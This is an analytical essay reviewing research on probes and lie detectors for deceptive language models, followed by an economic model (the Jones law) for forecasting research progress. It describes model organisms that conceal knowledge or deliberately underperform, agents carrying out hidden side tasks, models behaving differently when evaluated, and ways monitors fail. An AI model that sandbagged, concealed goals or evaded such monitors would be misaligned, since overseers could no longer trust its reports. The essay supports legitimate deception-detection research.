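The best-known test of probes on strategic deception is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues. Later papers call their detector the Apollo probe, after Apollo Research. In its training data, the same factual statement appears after an instruction such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and after a version with "deceptive" in place of "honest". Any difference in the model's activations on the statement therefore comes from the instruction. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a reproduction that reads layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

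The tests were much richer than the training data, and included scenarios in which the model played a role, concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that in some of them the model deceived without being told to, although the training examples had all used instructions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%.

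In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented the method at the UK AI Security Institute and could match that result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe's score for an answer is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should come from the averages of ordinary answers. The code instead set the threshold from the pooled tokens of all ordinary answers, which gives long answers more weight. After the correction, the same probe caught 73.2% of lies in the role-playing test, down from 96%.

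In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but their accuracy reached 70 to 80% on models above 7 billion and more than 90% on versions trained to reason. The researchers also found between 20 and nearly 100 different linear directions that carried information about deception, depending on the model, which suggests that deception might not be a single signal.

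### Liars' Bench and Anthropic's dishonest models

Two releases from late 2025 tested detectors on a wider range of lies. Liars' Bench, by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the belief is about. It includes prompted lies and lies that researchers trained into four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues describe its results as near chance in many settings, for both activation probes and detectors that use answers to unrelated questions. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that detectors had particular trouble when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie.

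Some of those failures could come from incorrect labels. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model answers a question correctly under neutral wording but incorrectly when the question seems harmful, and the benchmark counts the second answer as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check these labels for Llama 3.3 70B, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If every disputed label were wrong, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the errors affect published results.

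Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested detection methods in five settings where models say things they believe to be false. A third-party summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports that simple approaches worked best and that asking a model to classify its own statements gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-style probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in these tests. This is discouraging because a commercial model is closer to the probes' intended use than most test subjects, but we can't tell from a single model whether its capability or something else about it caused the poor results.

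### Lies that training put there

Cooney and colleagues wanted test models that believed the opposite of what they said. They trained 13 "model organisms", models given a flaw on purpose, from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One kind knows the user's gender and denies knowing it. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. Each reasons about its secret in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, so the researchers could check for the belief there. For comparison, they prompted ordinary models to lie about trivia the models demonstrably knew.

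| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The Apollo probe tended to score lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was near chance because the researchers had set its alarm threshold using ordinary chat, and that threshold didn't suit these models. A developer who used the probe with that threshold would have gained almost nothing from it.

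The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. The Apollo probe did no better than chance even when the researchers only prompted a model to keep the gender secret, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so the training must have made the lies harder for it to detect.

The most encouraging results came four months later, in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of material. In most transcripts, a model gives a true or false answer, then a true or false reply to a question like "Did you answer accurately?" The lies contradict either something already in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label them without investigating each model's beliefs. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are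 wrong. They also replaced the simple linear probe with designs that combine information from many layers and tokens.

They then tested the probes on seven of the organisms by Cooney and colleagues, plus one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.83 and 0.81 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths one. The median for their most flexible probe was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for both probes in June. On the rescaled measure, this is a gain of about 1.4 halvings in four months.

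This may be the closest the field has to two measurements on one scale, but the tests differed. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only one of the two Qwen versions and kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor also flagged, which may have removed hard cases. They also tested a baseline that uses no probe, only the probability that the model assigns to admitting the lie, and its median AUROC was 0.913, slightly above the probe's. So the gain since June may come partly from how the researchers selected the cases and asked the question.

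Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on agents. In SHADE-Arena, an agent gets an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the probe reads the activations that go with "Yes" and "No" replies to a question about whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. The probes' best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agent's actions. That closes over 40% of the gap to a perfect score. On BashArena, a larger set of tasks, the difference was smaller, 0.980 against 0.976.

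### Whether more data brings transfer

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that results on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training data grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. If that continues, labor spent on collecting examples should produce fairly steady progress. FAR.AI, where they work, had argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that answering questions about generalization would require much larger and more diverse datasets.

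Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on lie types included in the training, but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely above the score from asking a model without this training. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and mixing more kinds of lies didn't help. The detectors seemed to learn surface features. One trained on models denying that they could draw text pictures also worked on deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

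The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because their methods and tests differed. Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the model's own weights, while Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe on the activations of an unmodified model. Many of the FIBS tests involve a direct denial of something the model did or wanted, which resembles the training data in form. Hopkins and colleagues included sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake, and it isn't clear that this is lying. So it is still uncertain whether large datasets lead to general lie detection or only to detection of more kinds of lies, one at a time.

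Smaller studies support both views. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on every available kind of truth did about as well on each kind as the best individual probe. But many lie detectors in the same study failed when telling the truth went against the user's expectations, so they may have learned to detect broken expectations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for particular kinds of deception, based on tests of Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. Its most favorable comparison picks the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, which a developer facing an unknown lie couldn't do.

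Spontaneous lies, which a model tells without being instructed to, may be the hardest to catch. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a probe that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At the same threshold, it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. The missed lies were subtle, and the paper doesn't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But a company worried about its own models would mostly be looking for spontaneous lies.

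### A month of competition

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in *Aletheia's Quest*, a Cadenza Labs contest. It used three model families and two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The organizers' baseline probes scored between 0.46 and 0.71 on Notus, the harder set. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, led for most of the month with an average AUROC of 0.945 across both sets, and another team reached about 0.97 on the last day.

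Two EleutherAI researchers produced around 290 detectors in that time, with coding agents doing much of the work. The best baseline probe had averaged 0.644, so about two person-months of human labor reduced the error by 2.7 halvings. This would be a badly misleading measure of returns to labor on probes, because EleutherAI's entry relied mainly on a second language model that read the transcript and checked the facts, and used a linear probe only in special cases. When the team tested five linear probes on a wider range of material, each one gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies on at least one dataset.

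Even the language model's success was partly due to something other than detecting honesty. EleutherAI assembled 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect model could answer, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," so the reply could not reveal which denials were lies. Three judge models still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently because the suspect could usually answer the questions that a judge could answer. Such a judge could score well on trivia but be no help in detecting lies about a secret that only the suspect knows.

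### Probes in live systems

The published work on running probes in live systems is mainly about misuse by users, not dishonesty by the model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) studies probes that detect attempts to use a model for hacking. It relies on labels from another language model and does not settle whether the probes would transfer to other deployed systems. *Undercurrent* is designed so that a probe can stop a request before the next token appears, and a slow monitoring probe loses data instead of delaying the user.

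A company could therefore run an honesty probe on live traffic today, but would have trouble deciding how to respond to the alarms. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of an agent's honest steps and the errors were independent, an honest task of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes the general point that an offline score doesn't support a claim about alarms until someone specifies what one alarm covers and checks the threshold under the conditions of use. It cites a critic model whose interventions could make agents less successful despite its AUROC of 0.94.

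Hollinsworth and colleagues still recommend that developers monitor every potentially risky deployment with probes, since probes use so little compute. They also warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. The recommendation is compatible with the warning if a probe's alarm only triggers a closer look by a person or by a monitor that uses more compute.

### Why the scores do not form a time series

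Someone who wanted a quick chart of progress might collect the headline results in order:

| Date | Detector | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic's generic probe | Sleeper agents | AUROC above 0.99 |
| 2025 | Apollo probe, as first reported | Role-playing on Llama 3.3 70B | 96% caught at 1% false positives |
| June 2026 | Apollo probe, retested | Trained lies on Qwen models | AUROC 0.75 |
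| July 2026 | Baseline probes in the contest | Notus | AUROC 0.46–0.71 |
| August 2026 | Fine-tuned detectors | Unseen lie types on Gemma 3 | AUROC 0.70–0.75 |
| October 2026 | FIBS probes | Hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena | AUROC 0.987 |

The chart shows near-perfect scores in 2024, a sharp drop in mid-2026 and a recovery by October, mostly because the test changed. The models, kinds of lies, labels and threshold rules also differ from row to row, and one row isn't an AUROC. A different selection of results could show almost any trend. For example, *Rift* (2026), also from June, reports an AUROC of 1.000 for a probe trained on English lies that detected prompted lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. That is a real result about language, but including it would add a perfect score to the chart in the same month as the 0.75.

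A proper series would apply the methods of 2023, 2024 and 2025 to one set of models and lies. The retest of the Apollo probe is a start. Researchers would also need to test one method on many models, because probes can improve when models become easier to read. Cooney and colleagues did this for 31 open-weight models, and all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 on a small Qwen model to 0.95 on some larger ones, but was only 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set. The lies were all prompted, so the trend may not hold for trained ones. Still, some of the apparent progress since 2023 probably came from better models, and forecasters shouldn't credit that part to research on probes.

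### What counts as a lie

Labels depend on the definition of lying, and researchers haven't settled on one. Liars' Bench and the contest count any statement that a model believes to be false as a lie. EleutherAI objects that the traditional definition also requires an intention to make someone else believe the statement. In one Liars' Bench example, the model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, adds that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie, although nobody who reads the whole reply would be misled.

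In other cases the definition is too narrow. An agent reporting on a week of work could leave out every failure without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude misleading but true statements. This makes their labels more reliable, but a high score doesn't show whether a probe can detect such omissions.

Even with an agreed definition, researchers have to establish what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy, so an honest mistake doesn't count as a lie. The usual method is to ask a question neutrally and then again under pressure. Hopkins and colleagues did this, and a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of their labels. If role-play changes what the model believes, the detector may learn only to recognize a change of role.

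The maths organism shows how much a probe's score can depend on this. Cooney and colleagues count its denials of having a hidden goal as lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on it, give evidence that the model may not believe it has such a goal when it denies having one. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. If Hollinsworth and colleagues are right, the low score was mostly due to a flaw in the test. That explanation is convenient for them because they built the probe, but they supported it with a separate method for reading activations.

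FAR.AI drafted 13 principles for evaluating deception detectors, and attendees at its February 2026 workshop refined them and added two. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, five of the 15 emerged as must-haves. Researchers should establish the ground truth about whether the model is lying, specify what their method detects, and test whether it transfers. They should also state which changes in the world would make the method stop working, and describe the inputs they tested it on, including whether the model wrote them itself and whether a prompt asked for deception.

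The principles that attendees considered valuable but optional included testing on models of different capability and listing known failures. They gave low ratings to datasets of simple instructed lies and of sycophancy, which are used in much of the published work, because they thought these datasets were too easy or too far from realistic deception.

These rules make results easier to interpret, but each team can still choose its own definition. Two forecasters could agree on the labor, the rate of progress and every published score, and still give dates ten years apart because one requires evidence of intent. Smith and colleagues point out that many of the evaluation problems also apply to methods that only question the model, so switching from probes to interrogation wouldn't remove the disagreement.

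### Three targets

Researchers use at least three targets for honesty probes, often without clearly distinguishing them. The thresholds below are one reasonable way to define them precisely.

The benchmark target is an AUROC of at least 0.95 on a fixed, public test of dishonesty. The FIBS probes met this target on both SHADE-Arena and BashArena, and other probes have met it on narrower tests.

The transfer target is to catch at least 90% of lies at a false positive rate of 1% or less, on kinds of dishonesty absent from the training data and with a threshold fixed in advance. No published probe has met it across a broad range of lies. The nearest result comes from an organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company and deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate, but the researchers set the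 threshold using the same organism's honest answers rather than in advance. When the organism believed it was talking to a free-tier customer, with whom it behaves normally, the probe classified nearly all of its denials as honest. That may be correct, since the goal is inactive there, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would miss the goal. On three other organisms, the AUROCs of 0.63, 0.81 and 0.83 limit the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate to at most 64%, 82% and 84%.

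The assurance target is sufficient grounds to rely on the detector in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Cooney and colleagues give the example of showing that a model has less than a 5% chance of believing that it has a goal to copy itself out of its developer's control. Suppose other evidence puts that chance at 20%. The developer asks the model, which denies having such a goal, and a probe with a false positive rate of 1% classifies the denial as honest. If the probe catches 90% of this model's lies, the chance falls to about 2.5%, which is below the 5% limit. If it catches only 60%, the chance is still about 9%. The argument therefore depends on how well the probe works on the same model whose honesty is in question.

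Nobody has met this target, and Cooney and colleagues consider it far beyond current methods. Their sketch of such a safety case shows why better scores alone wouldn't be enough. To prove that a test model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else. That is itself a form of lie detection, so their tests may contain only the lies that are easiest to expose. A capable model might also recognize the evaluation and lie in a more detectable way than it would in deployment. Detectors can become less effective when developers train models against them, which the workshop treated as a separate research question.

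Cooney and colleagues are more hopeful about using a probe as one of several auditing tools, where it only has to detect something correlated with lying. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 could already help an auditor decide which transcripts to read first.

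## The equation linking labor to progress

To turn an estimate of labor into a forecast, we need a rule for how much progress the labor produces. Economists mostly use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes it as a standard approach to modeling innovation, and economists have since applied it to single technologies such as computer chips. Erdil and colleagues call it the Jones law of motion:

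(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is performance, and I is the research input at a given moment, such as the number of full-time researchers. The left side is the growth rate of performance, meaning its yearly change as a fraction of its current level. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research progresses when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, because they partly duplicate one another's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a second copy of the same idea is worth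 almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can find different useful things to do.

The exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects further progress. If β is above 0, each percentage gain is harder than the last, which *GATE* calls "fishing out". If β is negative, earlier discoveries speed up later ones. If β is 0, a staff of constant size would improve performance by the same percentage every year.

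### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5. Ten researchers work on a problem where performance starts at 1 and is growing by 20% a year. Doubling the staff multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, which raises it to about 26% a year.

| Performance rises from | Years with 10 people | Person-years | Years with 20 people | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 4.1 | 41 | 3.1 | 63 |
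| 2 to 4 | 5.9 | 59 | 4.4 | 89 |
| 4 to 8 | 8.3 | 83 | 6.3 | 126 |

Each doubling of performance takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, because of β. The larger team reaches the same performance 24% sooner but uses 52% more labor, because of λ.

These figures come from integrating the equation over time:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ ∫ I^λ dt

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the integral as cumulative research net of duplication. If λ were 1, the integral would be the stock of person-years. Each doubling of a large stock would then multiply performance by the same factor. This matches the rule of thumb from 80,000 Hours if we count progress in doublings of performance.

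With λ below 1, progress also depends on how the labor was spread over time. In this example, once performance is far above its starting level, keeping the same staff for twice as long quadruples it. Employing twice the staff for the same time uses as many person-years but raises performance by only 74%. The central estimate for honesty probes was 30 person-years, and if labor doubled every year, about half of that came in the latest year. We should expect that labor to have produced less progress than 30 person-years from a small group working for a decade would have.

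### Returns to research effort

Now suppose that staff and performance each grow at a constant percentage rate. The left side of the Jones law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. Growth in I^λ has to cancel growth in A^β exactly. I^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of the input, and A^β at β times the growth rate of performance, so:

λ g_I = β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

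The ratio r, the returns to research effort, is the long-run percentage growth in performance that results from 1% growth in research input. In the example, r is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so a staff growing by 10% a year can sustain performance growth of 8% a year. Much of the recent work on r is about whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating without more people or computers, which in the simplest models requires r to be above 1. For a subproblem, r is useful mainly for calculating how fast the staff must grow to keep up a given pace.

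All three numbers depend on the scale used for performance. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponential growth in research input should eventually produce exponential growth in A. For probes, a reasonable choice is 0.5/(1 − AUROC), which doubles whenever the error halves. If a constant staff halves the error once a year, performance on this scale doubles every year, so β is 0. If A is instead the number of halvings, it goes from 1 to 2 to 3, its percentage growth keeps falling, and β is 1. Both values describe the same history, so β means little unless we know the scale.

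### Four ways to estimate the exponents

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of research input. This needs only the two averages, but the result is exact only on the steady path. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this method for AI algorithms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that past algorithmic progress was fairly steady.

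A young subproblem is usually far from a steady path. If the ten researchers in the earlier example doubled in number every year, performance would grow at an average continuous rate of 29% a year over the first five years, and staff at 69%. Division would give an r of 0.42 instead of the true value of 0.8, because performance would not yet have caught up with the hiring. If the staff had stayed at ten, performance would still have grown, and the method would require dividing by zero. Slow growth in input can push the estimate far too high, as it seems to have done for the chess engine Stockfish, where Erdil and colleagues got 2.4 by division and 0.825 from a more careful fit.

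Dividing the rate of progress by the growth rate of labor gives implausibly high values of r for honesty probes. The gain between the June and October 2026 tests was about 1.4 halvings in four months, or 4.2 halvings a year at the same rate. That would make r about 4 if labor was doubling yearly and about 15 if it was growing by 21% a year. Both calculations attribute the whole gain to probe research, though some of it may have come from easier test cases.

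Linear regression uses more of the history. Taking logarithms of both sides gives an equation that standard software can fit:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log I

This regression requires frequent measurements, and performance has to rise in every interval because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. The best published score would often not meet this requirement, since it can stay flat for months. Longer intervals would remove the flat stretches, but the number of researchers, which the regression treats as roughly constant within each interval, could then change a lot.

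Maximum likelihood estimation can handle flat stretches and setbacks. The analyst adds random variation to the Jones law and finds the values of θ, β and λ that make the observed history most probable. Estimating three unknowns requires at least three intervals between measurements, and even a simple noise term raises the minimum to four. A trustworthy fit requires many more, and Erdil and colleagues had 255 data points for Stockfish.

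The method goes wrong if the analyst assumes the wrong kind of randomness. Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network, and a model that allowed only for small fluctuations could have produced biased estimates of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues also found that r changed substantially with a seemingly minor assumption about whether people working at the same time share the same luck or each have their own.

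Bayesian updating works even with a single observation. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Erdil and colleagues began with a prior whose central 90% for r ran from 0.027 to 37.5, a factor of about 1,400. Updating on one average growth rate for computer vision narrowed that range to a factor of about 3.

That looks like a lot of information from one number, but some of it came from the prior. To set the prior, Erdil and colleagues had to choose a typical initial pace of progress, and the method then tended to treat progress slower than that as a sign of diminishing returns. A single observation also isn't enough to tell whether the Jones law fits the field. Erdil and colleagues still prefer Bayesian updating to division, because division depends on the same equation and doesn't produce a range.

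The published scores for honesty probes don't form a series, which rules out regression and maximum likelihood for now. A Bayesian estimate is possible, but today it would mostly reflect the prior.

### Whose labor, and which performance

Even with years of good measurements, the estimate of r depends on whose labor the analyst counts. If labor on honesty probes doubled every year while labor in the wider field grew by 21% a year, the broader count would make r 3.6 times as high for the same progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, had this problem when studying language models. They first counted papers on language processing, but language models often use "residual connections", an idea that owes much to computer vision. Adding all vision papers would have brought in much unrelated work. When they instead counted labor and computing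 at OpenAI, they left out the academic research that the company builds on.

The count can also leave out inputs other than people. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. Suppose 80% of a budget goes to salaries and 20% to computing. If the number of researchers grows by 20% in a year and the amount of computing doubles, total input grows by 36%. An analyst who counted only staff would overestimate r by a factor of 1.8.

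A headcount may overstate the growth in research labor if newcomers are less able than the people already there. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this happened as the research workforce expanded, and that it explains a substantial part of the apparent long-run fall in research productivity. If so, ideas have not become harder to find as quickly as that fall suggests. The same could easily happen in a small field that takes in many new graduates.

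One basic check is whether the chosen input improves the fit over a model in which λ is 0, meaning progress doesn't depend on that input. Erdil and colleagues report that it often doesn't. Even with 66 yearly changes in American productivity, they couldn't rule out that λ was 0. Most people would still believe that research contributes to productivity, but they would need reasons other than this fit.

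Performance has a similar problem, because researchers often infer it from something else. Productivity growth is whatever economic growth remains after accounting for labor and capital, so the estimate depends on the figures used for both. One study put China's productivity growth at 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while the estimate from another data set is roughly zero. Researchers also can't observe the ability to detect dishonesty directly, and can only measure it on particular lies told by particular models. If half of the halvings in a record came from models that were easier to read, the r for probe research would be half the value calculated from the record.

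### When labor and performance rise together

Regression separates λ from β by comparing times when staff was high relative to performance with times when it was low. If both rise smoothly together, there are few such times. Under a rule of thumb from Erdil and colleagues, a correlation of ρ between the logarithms of the two series multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − ρ². In the American productivity data the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three. Twenty quarterly scores for probes would be equivalent to about two if the correlation were 0.95.

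This makes λ and β very uncertain individually, though it isn't a serious obstacle to estimating r. An r of 0.8 could come from a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.5, or from a λ of 1 and a β of 1.25. A funder would care about the difference, because doubling the staff tomorrow would speed up progress by 32% in the first case and 100% in the second.

Trammell proposes an experiment that might separate the two. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. Every group would start from the same level of performance, so differences in early progress would mainly reflect λ. The result might not carry over to people, who duplicate work in different ways. For honesty probes, the result would also cover only the part of the research that a computer can score.

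### When researchers follow promising results

The number of researchers can be an effect of progress as well as a cause. Suppose five people work on a subproblem and performance grows by 10% a year. One of them finds a much better method, growth rises to 40%, and 15 others join to use it. Staff and growth have both quadrupled, which suggests a λ of about 1, even if the newcomers have contributed nothing. If a funder then added another 60 people, growth would probably not quadruple again.

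The bias can also go the other way. People may join a problem because it is important and stuck. Staff then grows while progress stays slow, which makes labor look useless.

Researchers move toward problems where they expect progress, and in alignment subproblems this probably matters more than the other difficulties. The number of researchers in a whole economy changes slowly, mostly for reasons unrelated to last year's results in any one field. But a field of 4 to 29 people can double because one team changes its plans, and someone who trains probes for one purpose can switch to another within weeks. Career advice such as the 80,000 Hours framework also encourages people to choose problems where more effort seems likely to help. If they follow it, labor and progress will be correlated even if an extra researcher makes little difference.

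A longer record wouldn't remove the bias, because every year of it would be biased. Economists usually look for an instrument, which is something that affects progress only by changing the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues couldn't find a convincing one for Stockfish. In alignment, a funder could create one by choosing at random which of several equally promising topics to fund.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams inside AI companies random amounts of labor and computing, which they note would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Managers might well guess wrong, but at least the hypothetical increase in staff isn't the result of a breakthrough.

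### Where a subproblem may break the equation

Under the Jones law, a staff of any size makes some progress every day. But a subproblem that depends on one missing idea might show no progress for years and then be solved in a month. Analysts can add random jumps to the model, as Erdil and colleagues did for Stockfish, though leaps like Stockfish's in 2020 were still uncommon in their simulations. Adding jumps also requires evidence of how often they happen, and a record with one jump or none provides very little.

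The equation also sets no limit on how fast research can go. With λ at 0.4, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16 times as fast, and enough of them could finish any problem in an afternoon. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test each change before making the next. Trammell's alternative limits useful research input to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for dividing and combining their work. This limit could matter a great deal for 30,000 AI agents, though it hardly matters for 30 people.

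Performance has no upper limit in the basic equation either, but a benchmark usually has one. *GATE* accounts for this by multiplying the growth rate by the remaining share of the initial distance to the maximum, measured in logarithms. For example, if 5% of the test answers are labeled wrong, the maximum is about 3.3 halvings. If probes start at 1 halving (an AUROC of 0.75), the growth rate will have dropped by half when the AUROC reaches about 0.89. Someone who fitted the Jones law without a limit would get a high β and might conclude that lies were becoming harder to detect, when the wrong labels were the cause.

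Progress can also stall because researchers work on only one part of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which one component improves rapidly until another becomes the bottleneck. If half of a probe's errors come from the way it reads activations and half from poor training examples, perfectly solving the first problem can only halve the total error. Estimates of r from the years of rapid improvement would then be much too optimistic.

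Finally, the equation assumes that the problem stays the same while people work on it. Honesty probes have to work on new models, and if each generation makes existing methods less effective, we can subtract a yearly loss δ (delta) from the growth rate:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ − δ

With ten researchers, the values from the worked example and a loss of 10% a year, performance levels off at 4, because all further work goes into replacing the progress lost to new models. With twenty researchers, it would level off at about 7. If a company needed a performance of 8, neither team would reach it, no matter how many person-years they worked.

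## What the record of comparable fields shows

The record on honesty probes is too short to estimate r, the long-run growth in performance that follows from 1% growth in research input, so a forecaster has to use a value from a field with a longer record. The available values range from about 0.3 to more than 5, so the choice of field can easily affect the forecast more than any analysis of the probe data.

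### Chips, crops, medicine and the American economy

The best-known records come from Bloom and colleagues. For each case, they needed one data series for research input and another for the progress that followed. They defined research productivity as progress divided by the number of researchers.

The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. That number grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor.

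Measured by r, chips still showed high returns to research labor. An 18-fold rise in researchers over 43 years is continuous growth of only 6.7% a year, and dividing the 35% growth rate for chips by 6.7% gives an r of about 5. Each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate per researcher, falls whenever a growing staff produces a constant growth rate, which the Jones law predicts for any steadily growing field with β above 0.

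What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a newsletter's review of this research, describes the other cases:

| Case | Research input | Progress | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Company research spending divided by wages | Transistors per chip | 18 times the researchers, steady growth |
| Corn and soybeans | Effective researchers, counted narrowly or broadly | Yield per acre | 6 to more than 20 times the input, no faster growth |
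| Medicine | Publications or clinical trials on a disease | Years of life saved | More research per year of life saved, in the long run |
| US economy | Research investment divided by wages | Total factor productivity | Rising input, steady or slower growth |

The narrow count for crops covers only breeding and engineering better plants, and the broad count adds research on pesticides and fertilizers. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor, capital and other inputs. For the US economy, Bloom's team assumed a λ of 1 and got a β of about 3.1 and an r of about 0.32. With that r, doubling productivity takes almost nine times as many researchers.

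There are exceptions. What's New Under the Sun points out that research on cotton and wheat stayed about the same size for long periods while yields grew at a constant rate. In medicine, mostly before 1990, a constant amount of research sometimes brought constant or increasing gains.

Growth in sales per research worker also fell from one decade to the next at most publicly traded American companies, but it rose at some. Other researchers found a similar decline in Germany and a steeper one in China. In Japan the results varied by industry, and the overall decline was not statistically significant. So research productivity usually falls, but a single small field can go decades without a decline.

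### What the critics dispute

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) argues that Bloom et al.'s results depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

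Bloom and colleagues measured progress in chips and crops by percentage growth. For medicine they used the absolute number of years of life saved, because life expectancy had risen in a roughly straight line. According to Guzey and colleagues, crop yields and American productivity had also risen in straight lines, yet Bloom's team measured them in percentages.

An essay in an OECD book presents the dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find as a disagreement about interpretation. In its simplified example, constant research effort adds the same amount to crop yields every year, so the growth rate slows from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom's team would say that ideas have become harder to find, while their critics would say that nothing has changed, since the same effort still brings the same gain.

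Honesty probes have the same problem. If a probe's error halves at a steady rate, its progress appears to slow when measured in AUROC points. Anyone who uses an r estimated elsewhere therefore also has to use the scale on which it was estimated.

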